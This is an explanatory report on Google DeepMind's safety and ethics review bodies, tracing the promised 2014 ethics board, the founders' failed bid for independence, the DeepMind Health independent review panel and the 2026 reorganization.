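# Google DeepMind's safety review bodies, from the 2014 ethics board to the 2026 reorganization

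## DeepMind's place in Google and what a safety review body does

Google DeepMind (GDM) is the division of Google that builds the Gemini models, the AI systems behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. It grew out of DeepMind, a London research company that Google bought in January 2014. DeepMind's founders were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and they sold the company on the condition that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google and DeepMind have since created several other groups with a similar job. Each is a review body, a group that examines a project or model for safety or ethics and then advises on it, approves it or can stop it.

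### From a London lab to a product division

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before he took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and the company used games to test its early research. In December 2013 its researchers presented a program that learned Atari games such as Pong from the pixels on the screen and beat human players at some of them. The investors included Peter Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund and a trust led by Elon Musk, according to City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. DeepMind's website at the time was a single page, the news agency AFP reported in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014).

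Google confirmed the purchase but did not disclose the price and declined to discuss the details. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) put the price at £400m ($650m), while AFP cited reports of $400m to $500m. DeepMind stayed in London, and City AM reported that it would answer to Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, under the senior vice president Alan Eustace. The first public word of the ethics board came from unnamed sources, who told the technology site The Information that Google had agreed to the board as part of the deal. The Guardian repeated that report.

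DeepMind has held three positions inside the company since then:

- From January 2014 it was a research lab in London with a good deal of autonomy. Google reorganized itself in October 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind became one of the "other bets", Alphabet's term for its businesses outside Google, as Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* recalled.
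- In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the merged division as chief executive.
- In August 2026 Hassabis became chair of GDM and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then GDM's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and has no stand-alone CEO title of his own, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

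The turn to products changed what a reviewer has to judge. In its report on the merger, Data Center Dynamics described the old DeepMind as usually concentrating on long-term research, and Brain as having more of a duty to commercialize its work. A reviewer at a lab like the old DeepMind mostly had to judge whether a research project should go ahead and what Google could be allowed to do with the result. Under the arrangement that Pichai and Hassabis announced to staff in August 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. The app alone has more than 950 million monthly users. A reviewer today is more likely to have to judge whether a particular model is ready for release, with a launch date already set.

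### Advice, approval and veto

A review body's power depends on what happens when its members object. If they are advisers, the team can launch anyway. If the team needs their approval, it cannot launch until they give it, so indecision also delays the launch. If they have a veto, the project proceeds unless they use it.

The difference between a power to approve or veto projects and a power to advise depends on who can overrule the reviewers. If a chief executive can simply reverse their decision, they are in effect advisers. In medical research, US federal rules require an institutional review board to approve any study with human subjects that the rules cover. University or hospital officials may still reject a study that the board approved, but they may not approve one that the board rejected. Few bodies in the AI industry have comparable authority, because no outside law requires the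 company's management to accept their decisions. Advice can still be useful, because advisers who see a project early can change its design before anyone has spent a year on it, and an executive who overrides a written warning has to answer for that if things go wrong.

Review bodies also differ in whether their members come from inside or outside the company. Employees know the systems, can talk to the engineers directly and usually see a good deal by default, but they depend for pay and promotion on the company whose work they judge. Outsiders can be blunter and may be free to speak in public, but they see only what the company shows them. An external panel whose members the company picks, pays and can dismiss is also less independent than a regulator or an auditor with a fixed term.

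Review bodies also differ in when they meet. A standing body follows work over years, so it can remember what a team promised last time and raise concerns long before launch, but a group that meets every few months will miss most of what a company ships. A group that convenes for each launch considers the actual decision, but only once the money is spent and the marketing is ready. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's health unit were a standing body, while GDM's internal Launch Review forum takes up models as they come to release.

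When the merger created GDM, Hassabis (2023) told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that a new Scientific Board, to be led by Kavukcuoglu, would "oversee research progress and direction of the unit". It was a standing internal board, but this report does not count it as a safety review body because its stated job was to steer research and Hassabis gave it no stated power over the safety of a release.

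### Five questions for every case

Formal power is the first thing to examine in a safety review body, because its other features matter less without it. The evidence for it is a written rule stating which decisions the reviewers take part in, what happens if they refuse, and who can overrule a refusal. A body may have more influence than its charter gives it, if the chief executive listens to it, or much less, but the charter is the only part that outsiders can hold the company to.

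It is hard to tell from an organization chart whether safety reviewers are independent of the people who ship the product. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave Google DeepMind in early September for the Google organization that handles lobbying and public policy. Formally, the team would no longer report to the executive in charge of Gemini, a separation that auditing textbooks would recommend. But people inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Their worry makes sense if independence also means distance from colleagues whose job is to present Google's models well to governments. The reviewers' independence therefore depends on both who decides their budget and careers and what that person wants from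 the review.

Without enough access to information, reviewers can only check that a summary is consistent. Reviewers who receive a slide deck the day before launch depend entirely on whoever wrote the slides. Those who can run the model for weeks with its safety filters switched off can find out what it would do for a user who got around the filters. Many arrangements fall between these two, such as giving reviewers an early version of the model instead of the final one, or test scores without the test questions. More basically, reviewers have to know that a project exists before they can ask to see it.

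A company can disclose a review body's existence and remit, then its members, its findings and management's response, and it can stop at any of these points. Some secrecy is reasonable, because reviewers may speak more frankly in private and a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would itself be dangerous. Neither is a strong reason to hide the body's powers or the fact that it has met.

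A safety review body may not survive a reorganization. The Guardian reported in 2014 that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, was said to have led the DeepMind purchase. Pichai now holds that post, and Hassabis, who was on DeepMind's side of the deal, has handed over the running of the division. Jeff Dean, to whom DeepMind was to report in 2014, is leaving Google to start a company. A safeguard that depends on an understanding between particular people lasts as long as those people keep their jobs. A written procedure is more likely to survive, but a body can keep its name and lose its authority, or its staff can continue the same work after the name is gone, so each case needs to be checked.

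### Model cards and safety reports

Most outsiders never see a review body at work, but they can read the model cards and safety reports that developers publish. A model card is a short public document on what a model is, how it was tested and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and other researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2019 as a standard sheet to accompany a trained model. A safety report is a longer document in which the developer describes its tests for severe risks, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and gives its reasons for releasing the model. The labels vary between companies, and some developers combine both kinds of material in one document called a system card.

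The publication date of these documents matters as much as their existence. Suppose a company releases a model and publishes the safety report four weeks later. During those weeks, people ask the model about their health and use it to write code, and other firms build it into their products. Outside researchers can prompt the model and study its answers, but they cannot check the developer's reasoning, because they do not know which dangerous abilities the developer looked for, whether its testers used the released version or an earlier one, or how close the results came to the developer's own limits. If the report turns out to have a gap, it is too late to affect the decision to release, and withdrawing a model that customers already depend on is much harder than delaying it for a month.

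A developer that publishes a report late may have finished its tests before launch and needed the extra weeks to write them up, or it may still have been testing after launch. Outsiders cannot tell which until the report appears, and perhaps not even then. Companies also often release a "preview" or "experimental" version first, so a report can be on time for the official release but months late for the people who have been using the preview. And a developer can always meet a deadline by writing less. A researcher may learn less from a thin report on launch day than from a full one three weeks later, though only the launch-day report gives anyone a chance to object in time.

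### Two readings of the same history

One reading is that absorption into a product company weakens safety review, because of incentives more than anyone's bad faith. A company under competitive pressure rewards the people who launch products, every review takes time, and the reviewers work for the same management as the launch team. Some reporting supports this. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the latest move to keep Google from falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis told staff that the merged unit needed "greater speed" and simpler decision-making, and a safety review adds a decision. The Financial Times described the 2026 changes as a shift from the London lab's culture of scientific research to a business built on AI products, with control moving to Silicon Valley, according to Insider.gr's *Google*,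 a Greek summary of its reporting. According to Nolan, Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company lets his new team make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Dean was promoting the new venture at the time, but he had also spent 27 years at Google.

The other reading is that absorption into Google turned DeepMind's informal promises into working procedure. A small lab with no products can rely on trust between its founders and its owner, though the public can't check whether they keep their promises. A company that ships models to hundreds of millions of people has to decide who runs the tests, who signs off and what to publish. GDM first published its Frontier Safety Framework, the written rules for testing models for severe risks, in 2024, after the merger. Google's management has described the change in similar terms. In *Google DeepMind*,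 their joint announcement of the 2023 merger, Pichai and Hassabis presented the new unit as a way to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Mathur reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu said Google will keep human oversight of the process as models help build their successors. Both are statements of intent, and neither names a body with the power to halt the work.

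If absorption weakens review, later bodies should have less power over releases than earlier ones, and safety documents should come out late when competition is fiercest. If absorption builds procedure, later bodies should have clearer remits, and the documents should come out on time even for a rushed launch. Both readings could be partly right, since a company can add councils, frameworks and reports even as they become less likely to stop a launch. The strongest evidence would be a model that Google held back because its reviewers objected, but outsiders would have difficulty finding such a case. Nolan wrote in August 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its original June launch target, and gave no cause for the delay.

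## The ethics board promised in 2014 and the failed talks on autonomy

DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board because they were about to sell the company to Google, which had very different uses for their research. Before the sale, DeepMind could pay for good researchers but had no supercomputers or cloud infrastructure, according to Lessonist's *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2025), a blog's summary of the journalist's book on the AI race. Google had the computers, but it used AI mainly to sell more advertising, while the founders wanted AGI for much grander purposes.

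### A condition of the sale

In Olson's account, as reported by Lessonist, the founders turned down a higher offer from Facebook and sold to Google on two conditions: nobody would use DeepMind's work for military purposes, and an ethics board would oversee the development of its AI. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, gave a similar account in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017). He said Google's offer had not been the best in purely financial terms, but DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board" to oversee and advise on its operations. Tallinn's account is secondhand, as he said he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

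The founders still made a lot of money from the sale. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book on DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes a bidding war and puts Hassabis's share of the price at $136 million. But if Facebook did offer more than Google, the founders gave up money to get the board, so they probably saw it as more than a public-relations gesture.

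The Information, the first outlet to report on the board, wrote that DeepMind had pushed for it and that its members would devise rules for how Google could use the technology. Tallinn instead described a board that would oversee the lab. Overseeing the lab would require the cooperation of its managers, who had asked for oversight, while writing rules for Google would require some authority over its product teams, which had not. Neither company published a charter that would have shown which role Google had agreed to.

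Some AI researchers thought the idea was premature. One told the technology site Re/code that an ethics board smacked of self-aggrandizement, since the field was a very long way from needing to worry about such things. The ethicists Patrick Lin and Evan Selinger were more sympathetic in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies carried in February 2014. They pointed out that AI already had a part in flying planes, trading stocks and surveillance, mostly out of public sight, and compared DeepMind to someone who wants to be sure that a buyer knows how to be a responsible gun owner before selling him a gun. The comparison makes DeepMind's position look a little stronger than it was, because a gun seller can refuse the sale, while DeepMind's founders went to work for Google, which from then on paid for everything they did.

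### Three years of questions

Google did not confirm that the board existed when it announced the purchase. Senior people at DeepMind later did, and cited the board as one way the company was trying to lead on AI ethics. They would not say who sat on it, what its members discussed or, officially, whether they had ever met. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google these questions several times in the three years after the sale and got one answer on the record.

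In January 2016, at a DeepMind press conference about AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, a reporter asked whether the company would publish anything about the ethics board. Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and its discussions were confidential. He said its main purpose for the moment was to educate its own members, so nothing major had happened that would warrant an announcement. He added that the company might say more in future.

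A year later the newspaper asked whether DeepMind stood by that answer. A spokesperson replied that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI who had long experience of ethical questions in other sciences, and that teaching them the state of the art took a lot of time. This seems to contradict Hassabis's description of an "internal board", unless he meant only that the board worked in private. Three years after the sale, DeepMind was still talking about preparing reviewers and had not described any review. Since the sale, it had begun working with NHS hospitals, for which it set up a separate, public panel, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.

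Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* argued that AGI was worth worrying about, defended the silence. He said the board was meant to deal with long-term issues, so doing it well mattered more than doing it quickly. He could not think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to make sure the buyer used its inventions safely. Bostrom had a point about taking time and letting members talk frankly, but neither requires a company to hide their names. Lucid.AI, a Texan startup with a tiny fraction of Google's resources, had a six-person ethics board whose members were public.

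In 2019 Google tried the open approach and named an outside council of eight people to advise on its AI work, with four meetings planned for the year. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* reported that Google dropped the council after just over a week because of the controversy over several of its members. The critics did something useful by asking whether these were the right people for the job, though an executive could conclude that published names give critics a target. Nobody could ask the same question about DeepMind's board, where the answer mattered a great deal.

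### The meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015 DeepMind presented its plans at a meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, an early backer of DeepMind, attended, as did Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, identifies this as a meeting of a DeepMind safety board. It quotes Mallaby's account, in which Hassabis invited the two men in good faith and they used what they heard "to double-cross him". In December Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a rival laboratory, with Hoffman among its funders.

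Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by getting the best developers in the world onto a single team, which people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. A team without rivals could stop and check its work. The plan was always unlikely to succeed because it depended on very ambitious people agreeing to work under somebody else, and the reviewer remarks that it failed because of their egos. Once a second well-funded lab existed, DeepMind could no longer slow down without wondering what the other lab was doing.

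Musk had his own reasons. Larry Page, who then ran Google, thought it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Musk had reacted strongly against that view. Someone who had heard it from the head of DeepMind's parent company might reasonably decide that no advisory board would restrain Google, and that the remedy was a lab outside its control. Mallaby's version leans toward Hassabis's side of the quarrel partly because of how he researched it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis, though he also talked to other people. He is therefore a good source on what Hassabis felt in 2015, but a weaker one on what Musk and Hoffman intended when they accepted the invitation.

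This was probably an early form of the board that Google had promised. Five months later, Hassabis told reporters that DeepMind had convened its ethics board and was bringing the members up to speed, which fits a day spent listening to the lab's plans. If so, "progressing very well" was a generous description, because by January 2016 two of the attendees were backing a competitor. DeepMind's later talk of ethics experts from outside AI would also make sense as a change of plan after a bad experience with investors. However, Musk and Hoffman were neither Google insiders nor experts on the ethics of other sciences, so neither of DeepMind's public descriptions of the board fits them very well. DeepMind may have treated the occasion as a trial meeting with guests.

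Whatever its formal status, the meeting exposed a problem with outside reviewers. They are of little use unless the company shows them its plans, but in 2015 many of the people with the standing to question Google about AGI also had the money and motive to build it themselves. Other institutions handle this by requiring members to declare their interests, sign confidentiality agreements and step down before they join a competitor. Mallaby's phrase "good faith" suggests that Hassabis relied mostly on trust.

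### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

The strongest claim about the board's powers appeared in 2019 in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist. A person familiar with the sale told the magazine that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. According to 9to5Google's summary of the report, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created, "whenever it may be created". The source said the agreement was more than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

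On paper, the board could have decided what happened to the technology even if the company that had paid for it disagreed. That is much more power than an ordinary reviewer has with a veto, which can stop a launch but leaves the company owning the product and able to try again later.

*1843* reported a rumour that the board included all three of DeepMind's founders, but did not know for certain who sat on it. Futurism, a technology news site, took the same article to mean that Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled the board. Such a board would have been very different from Tallinn's neutral overseers. The founders knew their technology better than anyone and had shown that they cared about the risk, but they would have been judging their own life's work, with their reputations at stake. Giving them the final say would have protected AGI from Google but left nobody able to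 overrule the founders.

Another gap in the contract as described is that the board's control would begin only when AGI exists, and somebody would have to decide when that is. There is no agreed test for AGI, and the difference between a very capable system and AGI could be worth an enormous amount of money to whichever side won the argument. Until then the board would have had nothing to control. DeepMind's work for Google in those years included programs that set the brightness of phone screens and cut the power bills of data centres, and neither these nor a hospital app would count as AGI. *1843* reported that Google absorbed DeepMind's health unit in 2018 with little notice, angering DeepMind's staff, and as far as outsiders can tell, the agreement did nothing to slow that down.

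The agreement could also be hard to enforce. DeepMind was independent and had a choice of buyers when it signed, but after the sale Google owned it. A parent company can normally replace the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary, and directors it has chosen are unlikely to sue it or refuse to amend an inconvenient agreement. The usual protection is to give the right of enforcement to someone the parent cannot dismiss, such as a trust, a charity or the founders as private individuals. The agreement may have contained such a clause, but outsiders cannot check the claim of "solid legal backing" without the text.

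The evidence for this is also thin. 9to5Google and Futurism were both summarizing one magazine article, whose account of the contract came from one unnamed person who evidently thought well of the contract. It is plausible that Google signed something of the kind, because the founders had another offer and had made oversight a condition. It is much less certain that the document would have worked as the source believed.

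### Asking Google for a new legal form

The founders' behaviour suggests they doubted that DeepMind had an unbreakable claim to its own AGI. They began negotiating with Google over the lab's structure in the autumn of 2015, when Google was reorganizing itself under Alphabet and DeepMind's place was already an open question. They kept seeking a different arrangement for more than five years.

Olson broke the story of the talks in May 2021, when she was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists two of the options that DeepMind's leaders put forward:

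- A partial spin-out. In an arrangement of this kind the parent gives up some of its shares or some of its control, and the unit becomes a company with its own board. Google could have kept a large stake and a share of any profits. How much independence DeepMind gained would have depended on who held the remaining votes and on whether Google could still cut off the money.
- A legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use. This goes further, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to whom its managers must deliver profits, and nobody can buy control of it by buying shares. Its directors answer to a stated purpose. Google could have gone on funding the lab and using its research under licence, but it would no longer have owned what it paid for.

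The founders wanted a nonprofit structure because they believed a single corporate entity should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on, according to Olson's report, quoted in The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). The same worry had led them to ask for an ethics board in 2014. A board inside Google would add a check on the owner without changing the ownership, while a nonprofit would take ownership away from Google and reduce the need for a strong check. The founders had probably noticed by 2015 how little the board could do for them.

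The press reports of 2021 do not make clear what Google would have kept under either plan. Any workable deal would have had to separate DeepMind's everyday technology, which Google could go on using in its products, from AGI, which somebody else would control. The review agreement already made a similar distinction. This was easier to do in 2015, when DeepMind's best-known programs played games and a tool such as a phone's battery manager was clearly not an early form of AGI. It would be harder for a company whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot.

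The sums at stake were growing. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, more than Google had reportedly paid for the company. Five years of such losses would total almost £2.4 billion. Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much Google had already invested. Google was also pressing DeepMind to commercialize its work. The financial benefits of the early projects, such as better battery life on Android phones, were uncertain.

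In late April 2021, Hassabis told employees on a video call that the negotiations had failed and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Based on a tweet by Olson, The Verge identified this board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly the highest review board in Google. In January 2014, by contrast, The Information had reported that a board would make rules for Google's use of DeepMind's technology.

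The older board that DeepMind lost had no published powers and, as far as outsiders can tell, met very rarely, so it would be unfair to call it a working safeguard. Google's council at least had a name and a known place at the top of the company's review process, but it was not independent of the people who ran the business. If the council approved a risky project, the only person above it with a reason to object was the chief executive, who also answered to shareholders for profits.

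### Where the accounts disagree

Sources disagree most about what became of the original board. Lessonist, following Olson's book, says Google agreed to the board but soon abandoned it while folding DeepMind into Alphabet. But in January 2017 DeepMind was still telling The Guardian about the experts it wanted to bring in, and in 2019 *1843*'s source described the board as active and backed by a contract. According to The Verge, Olson's 2021 report did not mention the board's status.

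These accounts can be reconciled if "the board" referred to two things. One was a group of people who met in 2015, which Google or DeepMind could let lapse by not calling another meeting. The other was a contract clause about who would control AGI, which could stay in force for years even if the group did nothing. Olson would then be right about the group, and *1843*'s source would be right about the clause. This is a reconstruction, and it awkwardly implies that DeepMind's spokesperson in 2017 was describing reviewers for a board that had stopped meeting.

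The articles provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Olson wrote both the 2021 report and the later book. *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, her own summary of the book, casts Hassabis and Altman as "two utopian dreamers" who set off the AI boom, and its title shows that she thinks their ideals gave way to supremacy and exploitation. An early broken promise fits that account. Mallaby's long interviews with Hassabis incline him to see a sincere man let down by others, and he casts Musk and Hoffman as the villains of the SpaceX episode. *1843*'s source wanted to show that DeepMind had not given itself up on easy terms. All these accounts agree that the founders sought a binding check on Google's control of AGI, and by the spring of 2021 they had clearly failed to get the structure they wanted.

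### Why the founders lost

Conflicts of interest explain why the 2015 meeting failed, but little else. Once people who had heard DeepMind's plans were funding a competitor, Google's executives had a good excuse to keep outsiders away. These conflicts may also be why DeepMind sought ethicists next. But Musk and Hoffman had no part in Google's 2021 decision, and even a board of professors with no conflicts of interest could not have made Google accept a nonprofit.

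The lack of legal force better explains what happened to both the board and the talks. Google could let the board lapse because no outsider had the standing to demand a meeting. It could also negotiate for five years without conceding anything, since it kept full ownership of DeepMind as long as there was no deal. A deadline, or a right for the founders to buy the company back, would have put some pressure on Google, but the accounts of the sale mention neither.

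Still, legal force alone would not have been enough. OpenAI had the structure that DeepMind's founders were asking for, a nonprofit whose board controlled the company. In November 2023 that board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not uphold the decision against the staff and Microsoft.

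DeepMind was in much the same position with Google, so dependence is the most convincing of the three explanations. The founders sold because they needed computing power, and they needed more of it every year afterwards. After a spin-out, they would still have needed Google's money, but as a separate company with less claim on it. Few other firms could have covered losses of that size, and those firms would have had the same interest in control. The founders had real bargaining power for a few months around the end of 2013, when Facebook was also bidding. They used it to get a promise that was apparently loose enough for Google to let it lapse. After the sale, their main threat was to resign, which was a weak threat because they wanted to build AGI and could hardly do it anywhere else.

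Google had a stronger case than the founders' admirers tend to allow. Alphabet is a public company, and its directors would have had trouble explaining to shareholders why they had spent hundreds of millions of pounds a year on research and then given away its most valuable result. Three founders, or trustees they chose, are also not obviously more accountable to the public than a listed company subject to regulators and the stock market. The founders were right that one corporation should not control AGI, but the board described in *1843* would have given control to an even smaller group.

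Google offered review by its senior executives rather than independence. Singh reported that it also offered a larger team to study the ethics of AI. That second offer was hard to make persuasive in the spring of 2021. In February, Google had fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its ethical AI team, two months after the other co-leader, Timnit Gebru, had left in a dispute over a research paper. DeepMind's public statement gave no sign of a disagreement with Google. A spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group" over the years, and that it had both "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. The phrase "within the Alphabet group" leaves out the more radical proposal, since a true nonprofit would have been at least partly outside the group.

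Hassabis seems to have decided that he could do more from inside Google. He stayed after the talks failed and went on to run GDM after the 2023 merger. In Mallaby's passage on SpaceX, he is angry at the men who started a rival lab, which is consistent with his original plan for one team to build AGI carefully with nobody racing it. He had already accepted Google's ownership for the sake of that plan, and OpenAI's arrival ended it.

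## The independent reviewers of DeepMind Health, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind started a medical unit called DeepMind Health in February 2016, a month after Hassabis told reporters that the ethics board's discussions were confidential. The unit had a panel of outside reviewers who could publish whatever they found. The panel lasted less than three years, and no other body that has reviewed DeepMind's work has been made up of outsiders who reported to the public.

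### An app for kidney injury and 1.6 million records

DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs hospitals in London, in July 2015, after some of the trust's clinicians approached the company. Their first project was on acute kidney injury, sudden damage that stops the kidneys working properly. It affects 13 to 18 percent of people admitted to hospital and has few or no early symptoms, so doctors mostly find it from blood tests. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described clinicians reading test results on office computers at best, and at worst from scraps of paper or their own hands. It could take them hours or even days to find time to check the results.

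DeepMind built Streams, a phone app that alerted a nurse or doctor when a patient's test results suggested kidney injury. Streams used no AI. A standard NHS formula generated the alerts, and DeepMind's contribution was to deliver them quickly. Royal Free London introduced the app in January 2017 and said nurses reported saving around two hours a day. DeepMind Health did use machine learning in its research on eye scans, radiotherapy planning and, later, mammograms.

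DeepMind wanted real patient data to test Streams. The trust signed an agreement on 30 September 2015 with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. In October and November, the trust transferred identifiable, confidential information on 1.6 million patients, going back five years. New Scientist published a critical feature about the arrangement in April 2016, and that November the trust signed a new agreement with DeepMind itself.

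The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), its announcement of the ruling, the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test. The ICO asked the trust to do four things:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials;
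- explain how it would keep its duty of confidence to patients in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment;
- commission an audit of the trial, which the Commissioner could publish.

The ICO did not fine the trust. To impose a fine, it would have had to show that the failure was likely to cause substantial damage or distress. That would have been hard to argue, according to *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

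The ICO ruled against the trust, although some newspapers reported that it had ruled against DeepMind. UK law distinguished between a data controller, which decides what personal data is used for, and a data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The trust was the controller, so it had most of the legal duties. DeepMind still accepted some of the blame. It said it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and the rules on patient data, and people's fears about a well-known technology company working in health.

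### Nine reviewers and a pledge

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led the health work, picked the nine reviewers himself. They included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist. The reviewers elected Julian Huppert, a former MP, chair. Suleyman said he wanted people who could be "angry and critical" and that he had known none of them beforehand. The reviewers gave a slightly different account, saying that none of them had worked with him and many had not met him.

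DeepMind (2017) said in its response to the ICO that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". According to the panel's own report, which supports this, DeepMind announced the panel when it launched the unit in February 2016, two months before the New Scientist feature. But the Science Media Centre, which briefs journalists, wrote that DeepMind asked people in June to join. DeepMind may have announced the panel first and filled it later, in which case some members joined after the criticism had started.

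The terms were unusually generous to the reviewers. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, though Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing. They could talk to the press at any time, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Huppert wrote in his later review of the experiment, *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, that they could see anything they wanted at DeepMind Health except confidential patient information.

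However, the reviewers could not stop DeepMind from signing a contract or putting Streams into another hospital. Huppert described the panel as a sort of watchdog that gave advice and drew public attention to failings. If DeepMind ignored the advice, the reviewers could say so in their next report. That could damage the trust DeepMind needed from hospitals and patients, but the reviewers had this influence only as long as DeepMind chose to keep the panel.

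The reviewers also depended on DeepMind for their seats. At first they worked unpaid to show their independence, but they found that this made it hard for members without a sympathetic employer to give enough time. In 2018 they agreed with DeepMind on a fee of £6,157 a year for attending at least three of four meetings, a sum unlikely to silence a reviewer such as the editor of The Lancet. They also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice of anything they meant to publish outside the annual report, which did not amount to censorship. DeepMind's head of applied AI, the post Suleyman held, would have the final say on new members, so the executive responsible for the work could decide who would review it next.

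### The first report

The panel published its first report on 5 July 2017, two days after the ICO's ruling. The reviewers had commissioned a legal opinion on the Royal Free data from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve, who could see the unredacted contracts. He concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and found no evidence that it had broken its agreements with the trust or breached confidence. The ICO also treated DeepMind as the processor. Huppert wrote that the panel would have published Wainman's conclusions whatever they were.

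Once the opinion had placed the data protection issues with the trust, the reviewers said they would not comment further on them, because they had no role in reviewing the trust. That left the most controversial thing DeepMind Health had done largely outside their judgement, even though a processor can obey the law and still ask for more data than it should. The reviewers had also called for a mechanism to test software without compromising patient information. The privacy campaigners at medConfidential were scathing about this, replying that such processes already existed and DeepMind had used none of them. The reviewers did commend DeepMind for having since created simulated hospital data for testing, but they could have asked more directly why it had not used simulated data from the start.

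The reviewers examined security more closely. They hired First Base Technologies, a security firm, to examine the app, the connections between systems, the data centre and the way DeepMind wrote its software. The firm found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity, and the reviewers published the findings. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit. The business told him it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

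The reviewers also asked medical royal colleges to suggest specialists who could judge the clinical work, and hired a consultancy to study how people would use the app. These experts raised practical problems that an ethics discussion might easily have missed:

- The Royal Free had a dedicated team to respond to kidney alerts. An ordinary district hospital was very unlikely to have one.
- Clinicians could not use the screen while wearing surgical gloves.
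- A busy ward might receive so many alerts that staff began to ignore them.

The panel found no sign that DeepMind Health shared its data with Google, but it warned that the public might believe otherwise and that DeepMind had done too little to explain the relationship. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers themselves seemed unsure at the press briefing how the company applied AI to medical records. Hetan Shah, the director of the Royal Statistical Society, was more impressed by the independent review arrangement and urged other companies handling sensitive data to copy it.

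### The question about Alphabet

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published its second report in June 2018, and it shows that DeepMind had acted on much of the first. Streams now warned users when they lost their signal, and DeepMind had set up a group of patients and carers to advise it. The reviewers called public engagement the area of "most radical transformation". They were perhaps too lenient on security, writing that DeepMind had dealt with the weaknesses and needed no second audit that year, although DeepMind's own reply described several of the fixes as still planned.

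They also wrote twelve principles for judging the company each year. Some went well beyond the law, such as those against making excessive profits from the public sector and in favor of helping competitors enter the market. DeepMind agreed to the principles and assessed itself against each one. On profit, it said it would charge hospitals a fair fee and, where possible, tie payment to better results for patients.

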